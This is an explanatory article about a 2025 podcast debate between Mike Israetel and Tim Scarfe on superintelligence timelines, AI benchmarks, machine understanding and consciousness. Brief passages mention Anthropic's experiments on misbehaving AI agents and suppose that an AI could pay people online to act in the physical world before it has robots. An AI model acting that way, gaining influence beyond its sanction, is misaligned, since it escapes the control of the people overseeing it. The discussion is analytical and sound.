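# Mike Israetel and Tim Scarfe on Machine Learning Street Talk: the December 2025 debate on superintelligence

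## The conversation, the two speakers and the audience reaction

Machine Learning Street Talk's *I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix* (2025) is a podcast debate about artificial intelligence between Tim Scarfe, who runs the show, and Mike Israetel, a sports scientist who co-founded a fitness company. It came out on 24 December 2025 and lasts just under three hours. Israetel argued that machines far more intelligent than people are close and will probably be good for us. Scarfe disputed the timeline and pressed the more basic question of whether existing AI understands anything at all.

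### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but people set the threshold in different places. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten set it at AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave that a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. The replies included an offer to bet against the forecast at three to one and a question about whether a plumber does knowledge work. The question matters because, if jobs define AGI, a forecast can be right or wrong depending only on which jobs are counted.

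Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI well beyond human intellectual ability. People use this term differently too, and here the differences matter more. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the writer Cal Newport explains the term as used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects such systems to wipe people out. Yudkowsky means AI so much smarter than humans that nobody can hope to contain it. That definition assumes loss of control, which settles much of the argument about danger in advance. Israetel doesn't use the word that way. He thinks an AI can be vastly smarter than humans and still treat them well, so for him the danger is a separate question.

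P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a judgement, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and people who quote a figure often leave out the period it covers. Estimates vary widely. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, on the podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira (2026) asked Israetel for his estimate, and Israetel answered, "Bunch of zeros repeating." Shapira replied that everybody should get to at least one percent. He had advertised another recent guest, Steven Byrnes, as having a P(doom) of 90%.

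### The recording

Machine Learning Street Talk gives the running time as 2:55:46. In a list of 100 of its episodes from October 2024 to November 2026, only three are longer. A third person, Jared Feather, is also listed in the show notes as a professional bodybuilder and exercise physiologist. The episode opens with a workout demonstration.

The episode has two titles. The audio version's title is a line in quotation marks, "I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix", which refers to the film in which people unknowingly live inside a computer simulation. The YouTube title is "PhD Bodybuilder Predicts The Future of AI (97% Certain)". The 97% figure does not appear in the show notes. The chapter markings show that neither title gives a good idea of how the two men spent their time.

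| Part of the recording | Chapters, in order | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Workout demonstration; timelines and definitions of ASI | 10 minutes |
| Whether AI understands | Embodiment; neutrinos and abstract knowledge; learning from YouTube; diversity of intelligence; AI slop; simulation; consciousness and zombies; reasoning models; live learning | 69 minutes |
| Whether AI is dangerous | Benevolence; agency; game theory and the "Kill All Humans" fallacy; regulation and China | 37 minutes |
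| Life after superintelligence | Mind uploading and love; economics; the Matrix and suffering; transhumanism and inequality | 26 minutes |
| Debrief | AI medical advice; final thoughts | 34 minutes |

Israetel and Scarfe spent more than an hour, roughly two fifths of the conversation, on machine understanding. They spent about six minutes specifically on the forecast that supplied the YouTube title, and about four on the Matrix. That emphasis makes sense because Israetel's forecast, though it comes first in the recording, depends partly on the answer to Scarfe's question about understanding. If present systems only shuffle symbols that mean nothing to them, then a forecast that extends their progress by a few years needs further argument, and so does any claim about how benevolent their successors will be.

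Some of the chapter names need explaining. Embodiment is the view that intelligence or understanding depends on having a body that acts in the world. "Slop" is a common insult for low-quality text and pictures that people mass-produce with AI. The zombies are philosophers' imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. "Live learning", more often called continual learning, is the ability to keep learning from new experience after training has ended and retain what is learned. The simulation chapter, subtitled "Fire & Water", is the longest before the debrief, at thirteen minutes. Machine Learning Street Talk bills the simulation debate as "The Spiciest Part" in the show notes. The two speakers disagree about whether a computer that imitates a process thereby has the real thing. Scarfe was still discussing the question in November 2026, when Machine Learning Street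 Talk released an interview with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach that included a chapter called "Can simulated water make you wet?"

The reading list is just as mixed. About eleven minutes in, it cites three classic sceptical papers within twenty seconds: Hubert Dreyfus comparing AI research to alchemy, John Searle's Chinese Room, and Stevan Harnad on how symbols get their meaning. Later entries link to the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's experiments on misbehaving AI agents, Ray Kurzweil's predictions and a Vernor Vinge novel. Retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug, comes up in the chapter on transhumanism and inequality. The conversation was wide-ranging, and many of its arguments got less than ten minutes each.

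### The two speakers

Israetel has a doctorate in sport physiology from East Tennessee State University and has taught at the University of Central Missouri, Temple University and Lehman College, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him. Lonsdale adds that Israetel competes as a bodybuilder and in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. The physician and podcaster Peter Attia says Israetel founded the company Renaissance Periodization (RP) while he was still a doctoral student. While at Temple, Israetel concluded that he got more done when he wasn't teaching. He returned to teaching for a while, on a master's programme, then left to work in business full time.

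Israetel's large audience came to him for advice on lifting weights. He has more than 3 million YouTube subscribers, according to *BJJ black belt and fitness expert says he cried* on the martial arts site Calfkicker. He also covers AI, now on a separate channel, and Machine Learning Street Talk reports in its show notes that he calls himself a "dilettante".

Israetel is an unusually committed dilettante. In the podcast appearance that Calfkicker wrote up, he recalled crying while he talked to ChatGPT, and said he believed that "modern AI is US building God in the literal sense." He also expects people to take direction from AI, and told Shapira in 2026 that they should ask less how to instruct it than how to put themselves in a position to follow its guidance. His own use of AI is more modest. In the same conversation, he said it had barely changed in a year because AI couldn't yet do what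 he needed, such as sorting his email and running his schedule. But he said his company's staff had taken up Anthropic's Claude and were multiplying their output tenfold. So his confidence about the near future doesn't rest mainly on what AI does for him. He is extrapolating, and he says openly that the tools can't yet do what he expects of them.

Scarfe also has a doctorate. His podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, covers AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and advertises the main ideas of the field "with the hype surgically removed." Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly. Most of the guests are researchers or engineers, so Israetel, who had built his public career on muscle growth, was an unusual booking. In the episode list for December 2025, he comes after the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Yi Ma, and two days after a panel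 on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

Israetel and Scarfe have both argued against confident predictions of AI catastrophe, but for nearly opposite reasons. Israetel expects AI to become enormously capable and trusts it to behave well. Scarfe had earlier discussed the Munk Debate on AI, a public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, with David Foster. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, they found the panellists' arguments largely speculative and objected in particular that the physicist Max Tegmark, who argued for the danger, had given no credible mechanism by which AI would drive people extinct.

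Israetel had already debated AI doom with Liron Shapira for more than two hours in May 2025, and the show notes to the December episode link to the recording (Shapira, 2025, *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*). Shapira agrees with Israetel that "godlike AI is coming" and disputes only whether it ends well. Scarfe did not accept that godlike AI is coming, so Israetel had to defend a premise he could take for granted with Shapira.

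### Reception

Published commentary on this episode is scarce. Comments under the video are a poor substitute because commenters are self-selected and therefore not a representative sample of viewers.

There is better evidence that Israetel had become a figure in arguments about AI by then or soon afterwards, though it doesn't show that this conversation made him one. When he returned to Doom Debates in 2026, Shapira's introduction mentioned his "major interviews" on Machine Learning Street Talk and Bryan Johnson's podcast. It also said, without linking this to the interviews, that he had "gone viral on AI Twitter". A February 2026 post in which Israetel predicted superintelligence is at least as likely a cause, and Shapira spent about twelve minutes of the new debate on it. Israetel had also attracted interest before December, since Shapira said that their May 2025 debate was still the most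 popular episode his show had ever released.

The published criticism concerns Israetel's standing and is based on his other appearances. Calfkicker's *Dr. Mike Israetel Is In Love With AI, But Finds It Lacking* accuses him of finding limits in AI exactly where it competes with his business. He had compared AI, as a source of training advice, to "the biggest nerd that's never been to the gym", and said he would be careful about taking some kinds of advice from it. He does have a conflict of interest, since his company, RP, sells training advice. But he gave Shapira much the same assessment in 2026, saying that what his company tells customers has to meet a doctoral standard and that AI follows a moving body in three dimensions much less well than it follows text. Anyone can test the second claim, regardless of his financial interest.

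The remark about the nerd may cause more trouble for his philosophical position than for his business. A machine that has read every book on the squat but never done one is very close to what people have in mind when they argue that AI doesn't understand because it has no body.

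## When superintelligence would arrive

The "97% Certain" in the video's title presumably refers to Israetel's forecast of superintelligence, but neither the title nor the show notes specify the event or the date. Without those, the forecast can't be judged right or wrong. He made more precise forecasts on other occasions.

### The forecast and its definition

Lonsdale interviewed Israetel about medicine and AI in the 2025 episode *Dr. Mike Israetel on Miracle Drugs, the Aesthetic Revolution, Living to 200*. On Doom Debates in spring 2026, Israetel recalled telling Lonsdale that the arrival of ASI was "likely to be as early as 2026". He counted this among his "wacky predictions" and thought it was looking good. The wording leaves unclear whether 2026 was his best guess or the early end of a range.

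In a February 2026 post, which Shapira read aloud to him, he was firmer, saying that ASI was likely in 2026 and almost certain in 2027. He also gave a definition whose parts can be checked separately. The AI must do "many important types of currently human computer work" at least as well as people and orders of magnitude faster, which means at least a hundred times faster. The fields he named were science, mathematics, engineering and biology. The result should be invention, and change in industry and daily life, at rates "radically beyond our current base".

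Most of this is a low bar for superintelligence. A system that equals a good engineer would meet the quality requirement if it were fast enough, and it needs to do many kinds of work, not all. So superintelligence in Israetel's sense could arrive before AGI, which has to cover nearly the full range of work. He partly acknowledged this by writing "narrow ASI" in the same post.

The effect on the world is the hardest condition to meet, and Israetel wavered on whether it belongs in the definition. He told Shapira that he defines superintelligence by its impact. In the same answer he said that GPT-5.5, then a new OpenAI model, would have counted as superintelligent by the standards of 2021 because it thinks a hundred or a thousand times faster than people. But a model can be that fast for years before anyone's life changes much.

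### In the cloud and in the physical world

Israetel expected AI to become superintelligent long before it gained physical power. He predicted that AI would be "godlike in the cloud" within several years, superintelligent by almost every measure by 2028, and running working robots in factories and homes by 2030. But he thought an AI that could run its own mines, chip factories and power supply without people was five to ten years off "if I'm being psychotically optimistic, maybe more like fifteen". Counted from 2026, that is between 2031 and 2041. He argued that "atoms are harder than bits", because software can improve overnight but somebody has to build a billion robots.

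The distinction is sensible, and he later bases part of his case for peaceful AI on it. But Shapira pointed out that an AI without robots can pay people online to do things, and Israetel agreed. An AI could therefore influence the physical world well before it stops depending on people.

His point about atoms also applies to factories, which weakens the February post's prediction of a "massive, broad industrial revolution" soon after narrow ASI. Israetel could reply that people will build what the AI designs, and he did tell Shapira that in 2027 AI would be improving microprocessors and the technology around them. But the revolution would still depend on how fast people can build. In 2025 he had seemed to allow more time for changes to the human body than for changes to factories. According to Lonsdale, he expected the "aesthetic revolution" to start in the 2030s.

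### Long tasks

Any predicted date for superintelligence depends on what models can already do. Israetel and Scarfe spent seven and a half minutes on whether reasoning models actually reason. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by having it attempt problems many times and reinforcing the steps that led to correct answers. A sceptic can argue that such a model has only learnt to produce text that looks like reasoning. If so, it should do badly on long tasks, where small mistakes pile up, and on problems unlike those in its training.

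METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on long tasks, and the show notes link to its evaluations half a minute into the chapter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. In its simplest form the curve is

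p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". A five-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may finish in minutes.

Around the time of the debate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For an 80% chance of success, its horizon was 27 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described how quickly forecasts then became outdated. In January she had guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March,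 Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A forty-hour horizon would be about eight times that of Opus 4.5, less than a year later. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

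Two statistical checks suggest that the growth is real, although the exact horizons are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one therefore took little improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, was much harder. All the growth since the debate has been on the hard part of the scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

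A more serious problem is the choice of tasks. Developers can reinforce good steps only where they can tell success from failure, which is easy in code and mathematics but hard in work such as choosing a research direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at some of this harder work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

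Everyday research inside AI companies may be closer to the second kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Because those horizons are estimates, the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. If real work improved at the benchmark's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about eighteen months, which wouldn't weaken Israetel's position much. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations.

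### Unfamiliar puzzles and lasting memory

A long task may still be familiar. The ARC puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, test whether a system can work out something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a route to it. People can solve all the games.

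The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In the spring, they had seemed to support the sceptics. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. The results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

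According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote out the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. As a practical ability, this is reasoning, and it shows that such models do more than repeat familiar patterns. Only the strongest models can do this, though. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A game with fixed rules and a definite win is also more like code and mathematics than like choosing a research direction.

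The sceptics' other objection, in the chapter "The Live Learning Problem", has held up better. A person keeps what they learn on the job, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once the model is in use. It therefore starts each new conversation without any information from the last one unless someone supplies notes. Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, summarised interviews that leading AI figures gave in January 2026 and listed continual learning among the abilities today's systems lack.

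Memory greatly improves models' performance on the ARC games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense a long history instead of losing it. No leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning too. But this memory lasts only within a session. Neither set-up changes the model's weights, so playing one game doesn't make it better at later ones.

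Whether the lack of continual learning delays superintelligence depends on the definition. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that models able to take in enormous amounts of text at once may transform the economy without continual learning, according to Frontier Voices' *Superintelligence*. If he is right, ASI as Israetel defines it would not need continual learning either. The lack matters more under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, because a system that cannot retain a skill has hardly acquired it.

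### The forecast in December 2026

Israetel's condition on speed is the easiest to accept as met. Models write text and code far faster than people, although somebody often has to check the result. Israetel mentioned mathematicians who needed days or weeks to check a proof from GPT-5.5. On quality, the best models match or beat skilled people at a lot of work with checkable answers but fall short where the work calls for judgement. That record fits Israetel's lenient wording, "many important types" of computer work.

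Results in mathematics have supported Israetel's view on invention. OpenAI reported that by July GPT-5.6 had solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Israetel had predicted in February that a "cornucopia of scientific discoveries" would open towards the end of 2026, so in mathematics the discoveries came, if anything, early.

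AI research itself has sped up, though not radically. Newsroom America reports METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A doubling would be a great deal for one company, but far less than a speedup of orders of magnitude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't examine much of the basis for the estimate.

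Israetel's predictions about biology are harder to score. He told Shapira that AI would be discovering life-extending drugs in 2027, so that prediction isn't due yet. Even a very good molecule then needs years of human trials, however fast an AI can think.

The forecast looks weakest for industry, because an industrial revolution depends on adoption as well as capability. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why the lag between the two might be short or long. A capable enough AI could do the integration and security work that slowed the adoption of computers. Regulation could lengthen the lag, though it had delayed even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years. A delay half that long would push a broad industrial revolution past the end of 2027.

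If capability is enough, ASI in Israetel's sense has more or less arrived in 2026, as he thought likely. But he told Shapira that impact is part of the definition, and by that standard mathematics is the clearest case so far. He was nearly certain about 2027, and there is still a year left for that prediction to come true.

Other forecasts can sound slower than Israetel's because they concern different things. In February 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to Frontier Voices. He expected AI to automate coding end to end within one or two years, but was less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a Mars mission. A country of geniuses would presumably have to do those tasks too. Israetel's ASI only has to do many important types of work, so it could arrive in 2027, years before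 Amodei's country of geniuses.

Shapira said his timelines were a little shorter than Israetel's, yet he expected "robustly superhuman" AI only within the next decade, if not sooner. The word "superhuman" probably explains much of the difference between their forecasts, since Israetel's definition requires only human-quality work done far faster.

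## Whether a machine can understand without a body

A machine could meet Israetel's definition of superintelligence without understanding anything, because the definition covers only the machine's work and its results. Scarfe wanted to know whether anything in the machine grasps what the work is about. He and Israetel disagreed about whether anything can understand the world without a body that acts in it, and about whether simulating a mind is enough for a computer to have one. These are separate questions, because a computer that controls a robot has a body but may still only simulate a mind.

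### Dreyfus, Searle and Harnad

The three sceptics cited in the show notes disagree about what a machine lacks.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1965 for RAND, an American research institute. He looked at work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found quick success on easy cases followed by stagnation. The title refers to alchemists, who mistook their early successes for progress towards turning lead into gold. Dreyfus thought people could do things that digital computers couldn't, such as noticing a promising part of a chessboard without counting out every move, or using context to understand an ambiguous sentence without listing all its readings. Two years later, he made the body central to his argument in "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent".

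Dreyfus lost a game of chess to a computer program in 1967, but he was right that programmers would struggle to write down common sense as rules. Language models learn patterns from examples instead of relying on such rules, and they handle ambiguous sentences well. So his criticism of hand-written rules mostly doesn't apply to them, but his argument about the body still does.

In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes back answer those questions. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since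 he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics can fairly respond that the man might be unaware of an understanding he is helping to produce, much as he is unaware of what his neurons are doing.

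Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle thought this wouldn't help, because the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He thought understanding required something with the causal powers of a brain, so his argument gives little support to people who think AI needs a body.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that senses do help. In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed tying a basic vocabulary to the senses. A system would learn from examples to recognise horses and stripes, and attach words to those abilities. It could then learn much of the remaining vocabulary from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for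 example, can identify the first zebra they see after reading that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

### Neutrinos, YouTube and slop

Trillions of neutrinos, particles with no electric charge and almost no mass, pass through each of us every second. Nobody has ever felt one, yet physicists know a great deal about them. So understanding a thing can't require sensing it, and a language model's lack of senses seems a poor reason to deny that it understands. Machine Learning Street Talk's notes don't credit the neutrino example to either speaker, but it suits Israetel's side.

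If the argument succeeds, it shows that people can understand neutrinos without sensing them, but not that someone who had never sensed anything could. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle in 1930 because other people's measurements suggested that energy went missing in a type of radioactive decay. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines confirmed its existence in 1956 with a detector they had set up beside a nuclear reactor. People had to build, adjust and read equipment at every stage. For Harnad, "neutrino" could be a word like "zebra", but with a much longer chain of definitions behind it.

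The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta puts even more weight on practice. The show notes link to her book *The Brain Abstracted* under the neutrino chapter. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong* (2026), Scarfe says the book probably influenced his thinking in 2025 more than anything else. Chirimuuta there compares scientific knowledge to touch, because scientists have to pick things up and change them to learn about them. She calls this view "haptic realism" and contrasts it with our tendency to think of scientific knowledge as a kind of sight, as if scientists stood back and looked.

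But most people who know what a neutrino is have never been near a detector and learned about it from reading or from someone else. If they can understand neutrinos by relying on physicists' contact with the world, perhaps a language model can too. A defender of embodiment can answer that human readers already have a basic vocabulary from their own senses, which a model that learns only from text lacks. I don't see how the neutrino example could settle that, since every physicist has a body.

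Video might supply the shapes, sounds and movement that text lacks, which is why it matters whether AI can learn from YouTube. A model that learns from video can connect the word "horse" to the look of a horse. To predict the next moment of a clip in which a glass falls, it has to learn something about how glasses fall. But a model that only watches can't push things to find out what causes what.

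In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much acting matters, using pairs of kittens that they otherwise kept in the dark. One kitten walked around a striped enclosure while pulling the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to guide their paws by sight and avoid a drop. The passengers didn't, though they recovered after about two days of moving around freely in the light. Acting clearly mattered, at least for controlling a body, but it is less clear whether it matters for understanding a glass. AI can also act without a body, as GPT-6 did when it worked out the unfamiliar ARC games by trying moves.

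The chapter on AI slop raises a different worry, that a system may have learnt how writing sounds without learning what it is about. We'd expect such a system to produce smooth text that contains nothing. However, people were writing empty text long before language models, and the amount of slop online depends heavily on what people choose to publish. A system's worst work is also a poor guide to what it can do.

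Scarfe gives a better version of the complaint in the special edition. He calls Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "absolutely amazing", but considers it automation, only as good as the user's ability to specify and supervise the work. If so, much of the understanding behind a good result is the user's. That was a reasonable view in January 2026, but it fits badly with the later ARC results, because those games come without instructions.

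### Israetel on AI and exercise

Israetel's remark about the nerd who has never been to the gym sounds like something Scarfe would say. Israetel made it on a Men's Health podcast, where he gave three reasons why AI was not yet a good personal trainer. It has no human body, so it won't allow for a client's tiredness unless the client mentions it. Its developers haven't trained it on enough video, so it can't predict the next part of a squat from the position of someone's knees. And it forgets old workouts as the conversation gets longer.

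Two of these are gaps that developers could close with more video and better memory. The remark about the body is closer to a concession, but Israetel's example is again about missing information. A human coach also sees the client's tiredness rather than feeling it, and a camera might be enough for that. Israetel also expected AI to design, coach and adapt people's workouts in "probably a few years", so he evidently didn't think it needed a body first.

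Israetel's remark to Shapira that AI follows movement less well than text also describes a gap that developers could close. It came up because Shapira had followed an AI's advice on his pull-ups for a month and showed Israetel the result. Israetel thought the pull-ups looked good but told him to lower himself into a full hang. Shapira said he avoided this because his ligaments are unusually loose, and Israetel agreed that Shapira should keep a slight bend. One case doesn't prove much, but Israetel, an expert with a body, also needed to be told about Shapira's ligaments.

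Israetel can concede that AI lacks some knowledge people get through their bodies without accepting that only a body can provide it. If models that learn from video alone come to judge a squat as well as an experienced coach, he will have been right about the gap. If they improve only after they start controlling robots, that would be good evidence that a body matters. Scarfe could accept that a machine coaches perfectly and still deny that it understands, but then no test of coaching could prove him wrong.

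### Fire and water

Searle also pointed out in his 1980 paper that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated storm to leave anyone wet. The computer calculates numbers that stand for heat and rain, but it doesn't produce any heat or rain. Searle asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to be different. On this view, a perfect simulation of a brain would calculate what the neurons do without producing a mind.

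Functionalists reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding seven and five really does add them, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. A process counts as addition because of how its output relates to its input, whereas fire has to release heat. Functionalists think mental states are like addition in this respect. On their view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by bodily damage and makes a creature pull away, complain and avoid the cause in future. Anything that plays this role is pain, whether it happens in neurons or silicon.

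Both sides can accept that simulating something sometimes reproduces it, as with addition, and sometimes doesn't, as with fire. They disagree about which of these the mind resembles, and the answer may differ for different parts of the mind. Reasoning looks a lot like addition. A proof is valid whoever or whatever finds it, so a computer that proves a theorem hasn't merely simulated a proof. Consciousness is harder to classify, because pain seems to involve a feeling as well as a functional role.

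A functionalist might add that simulated rain does make simulated people wet. *Questioning Computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an objection from Sahil. Suppose a perfect simulation of you opens a simulated window because it is too hot. Its thoughts about temperature concern only the simulated temperature, so it can't look after whatever really keeps it running. Sahil predicts that language models will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very wilfully. A commenter on the post replied that many copies of himself are probably in simulations already, and that he can still reason about who is running them and why. Engineers could also connect the simulated person to a thermometer in the data centre, and then its thoughts could be about real heat. Sahil's objection, like Harnad's, therefore seems to be more about missing connections to the world than about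 computers.

### Zombies and Israetel's test for consciousness

The philosopher David Chalmers made zombies famous as an argument about consciousness. His version is an exact physical copy of a person that feels nothing. Chalmers argues that because we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, it is possible, and so the physical facts alone don't guarantee consciousness. If he is right, playing the right functional role doesn't guarantee it either. Many opponents reject the step from conceivable to possible. Others deny that we can coherently conceive of a zombie.

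In July 2025 Israetel said ChatGPT was "conscious 100%" because it can tell you what it is. The problem with this test is that a philosophical zombie would also insist that it was conscious. When Shapira read the quote back to him in 2026, Israetel defined consciousness as self-awareness and said it comes in degrees. In his view, a dog that chases its own tail has a little, people lose it as they get drunk, and a Buddhist monk who can watch each thought go by has a lot. He put ChatGPT somewhere on this scale, and expected a superintelligence watching a million webcams to be far more conscious than humans are.

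Defining consciousness this way avoids the zombie question of whether a system could know all about itself and feel nothing. Israetel also undermined his own evidence. He said an early ChatGPT knew little about what it was because its training text contained hardly any descriptions of language models, while the latest version knew a great deal. That suggests it learned about itself largely by reading, as a person might learn their blood type from a hospital file. His point that a model can examine what it has just written was stronger. According to Calfkicker, he had also talked GPT-4 through what he thought consciousness requires and it agreed with him, but chatbots agree with people rather easily.

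Functionalism has better defences than this. *What is a non-functional account of consciousness supposed to be?* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, questions what the alternative would be. Traditional dualism gives consciousness a role by having a non-physical mind act on the body, but scientists should be able to detect that interaction and haven't. If consciousness has no effects at all, it isn't even why people talk about it, and accepting zombies means accepting that implausible conclusion. Searle avoids this problem because he thinks consciousness does have effects and that brains produce it biologically. Someone can therefore reject zombies and still doubt that a computer could be conscious.

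### Uploading, the Matrix and suffering

The answer matters a lot for Israetel, who told Shapira that most people would eventually abandon their biological bodies and start "living in the cloud", perhaps with a robot body to use. If functionalism is true, a sufficiently accurate copy of someone's mind would think and feel. If consciousness is more like fire, which a simulation doesn't produce, the copy would talk about its wonderful new life without experiencing it.

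Even a conscious copy might not be the person who wanted to be uploaded. If the procedure left the original body alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would still grow old. Israetel's plan requires functionalism, at least if the upload runs on an ordinary computer, but it also requires a theory of personal identity in which being copied counts as surviving.

The Matrix is a slightly different case because people in the film keep their brains and bodies, so someone could live like that even if Searle is right. The functionalist answer matters if people give up their brains or want company from characters who exist only in the simulation. Love for a simulated partner would be one-sided if nobody were there to return it, which is presumably why the same chapter covers uploading and the future of love.

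Israetel and Scarfe also discussed whether a good life needs suffering. In the film, the machines first built a perfect world, but people wouldn't accept it. The usual argument for suffering, that people value achievements partly because they are hard and grow by getting through bad times, is mainly an argument for difficulty. A simulated world could have heavy weights and lost chess games without having cancer. Israetel's own trade depends on this distinction. When Shapira told him that a deadlift was already challenging, Israetel replied that "the challenge is part of the fun". Unlike most people who suffer, Shapira could stop whenever he liked.

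Functionalism also makes the Matrix morally riskier to build. If functionalists are right, the pain of simulated people is real, and whoever runs the simulation is responsible for it.

### The mountain and the helicopter

Scarfe returned to the dispute about 33 minutes into the January 2026 special edition. He began with a comparison from the philosopher Anna Ciaunica, who said that nobody reaches the top of a mountain without taking the first step, and that every step matters. Scarfe called functionalism the biggest misconception in AI. In his view, functionalists care only about the abilities at the summit, such as reasoning and playing chess, and ignore the path and what the mountain is made of.

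Israetel replied that the human experience of climbing a mountain also consists of signals between groups of neurons, so by Scarfe's standard people don't truly know anything either: "it's just neural network calculus all the way down." He added that a helicopter gets up a mountain much better than a person does but can't reason or plan at all.

The reply about neurons is the stronger of the two. If Scarfe says that a machine only processes signals, he has to explain what brains do beyond that. The helicopter example shows that getting around in the physical world doesn't require intelligence, but few defenders of embodiment think a body is sufficient. The example also helps Ciaunica's case a little, because the helicopter reaches the summit without climbing.

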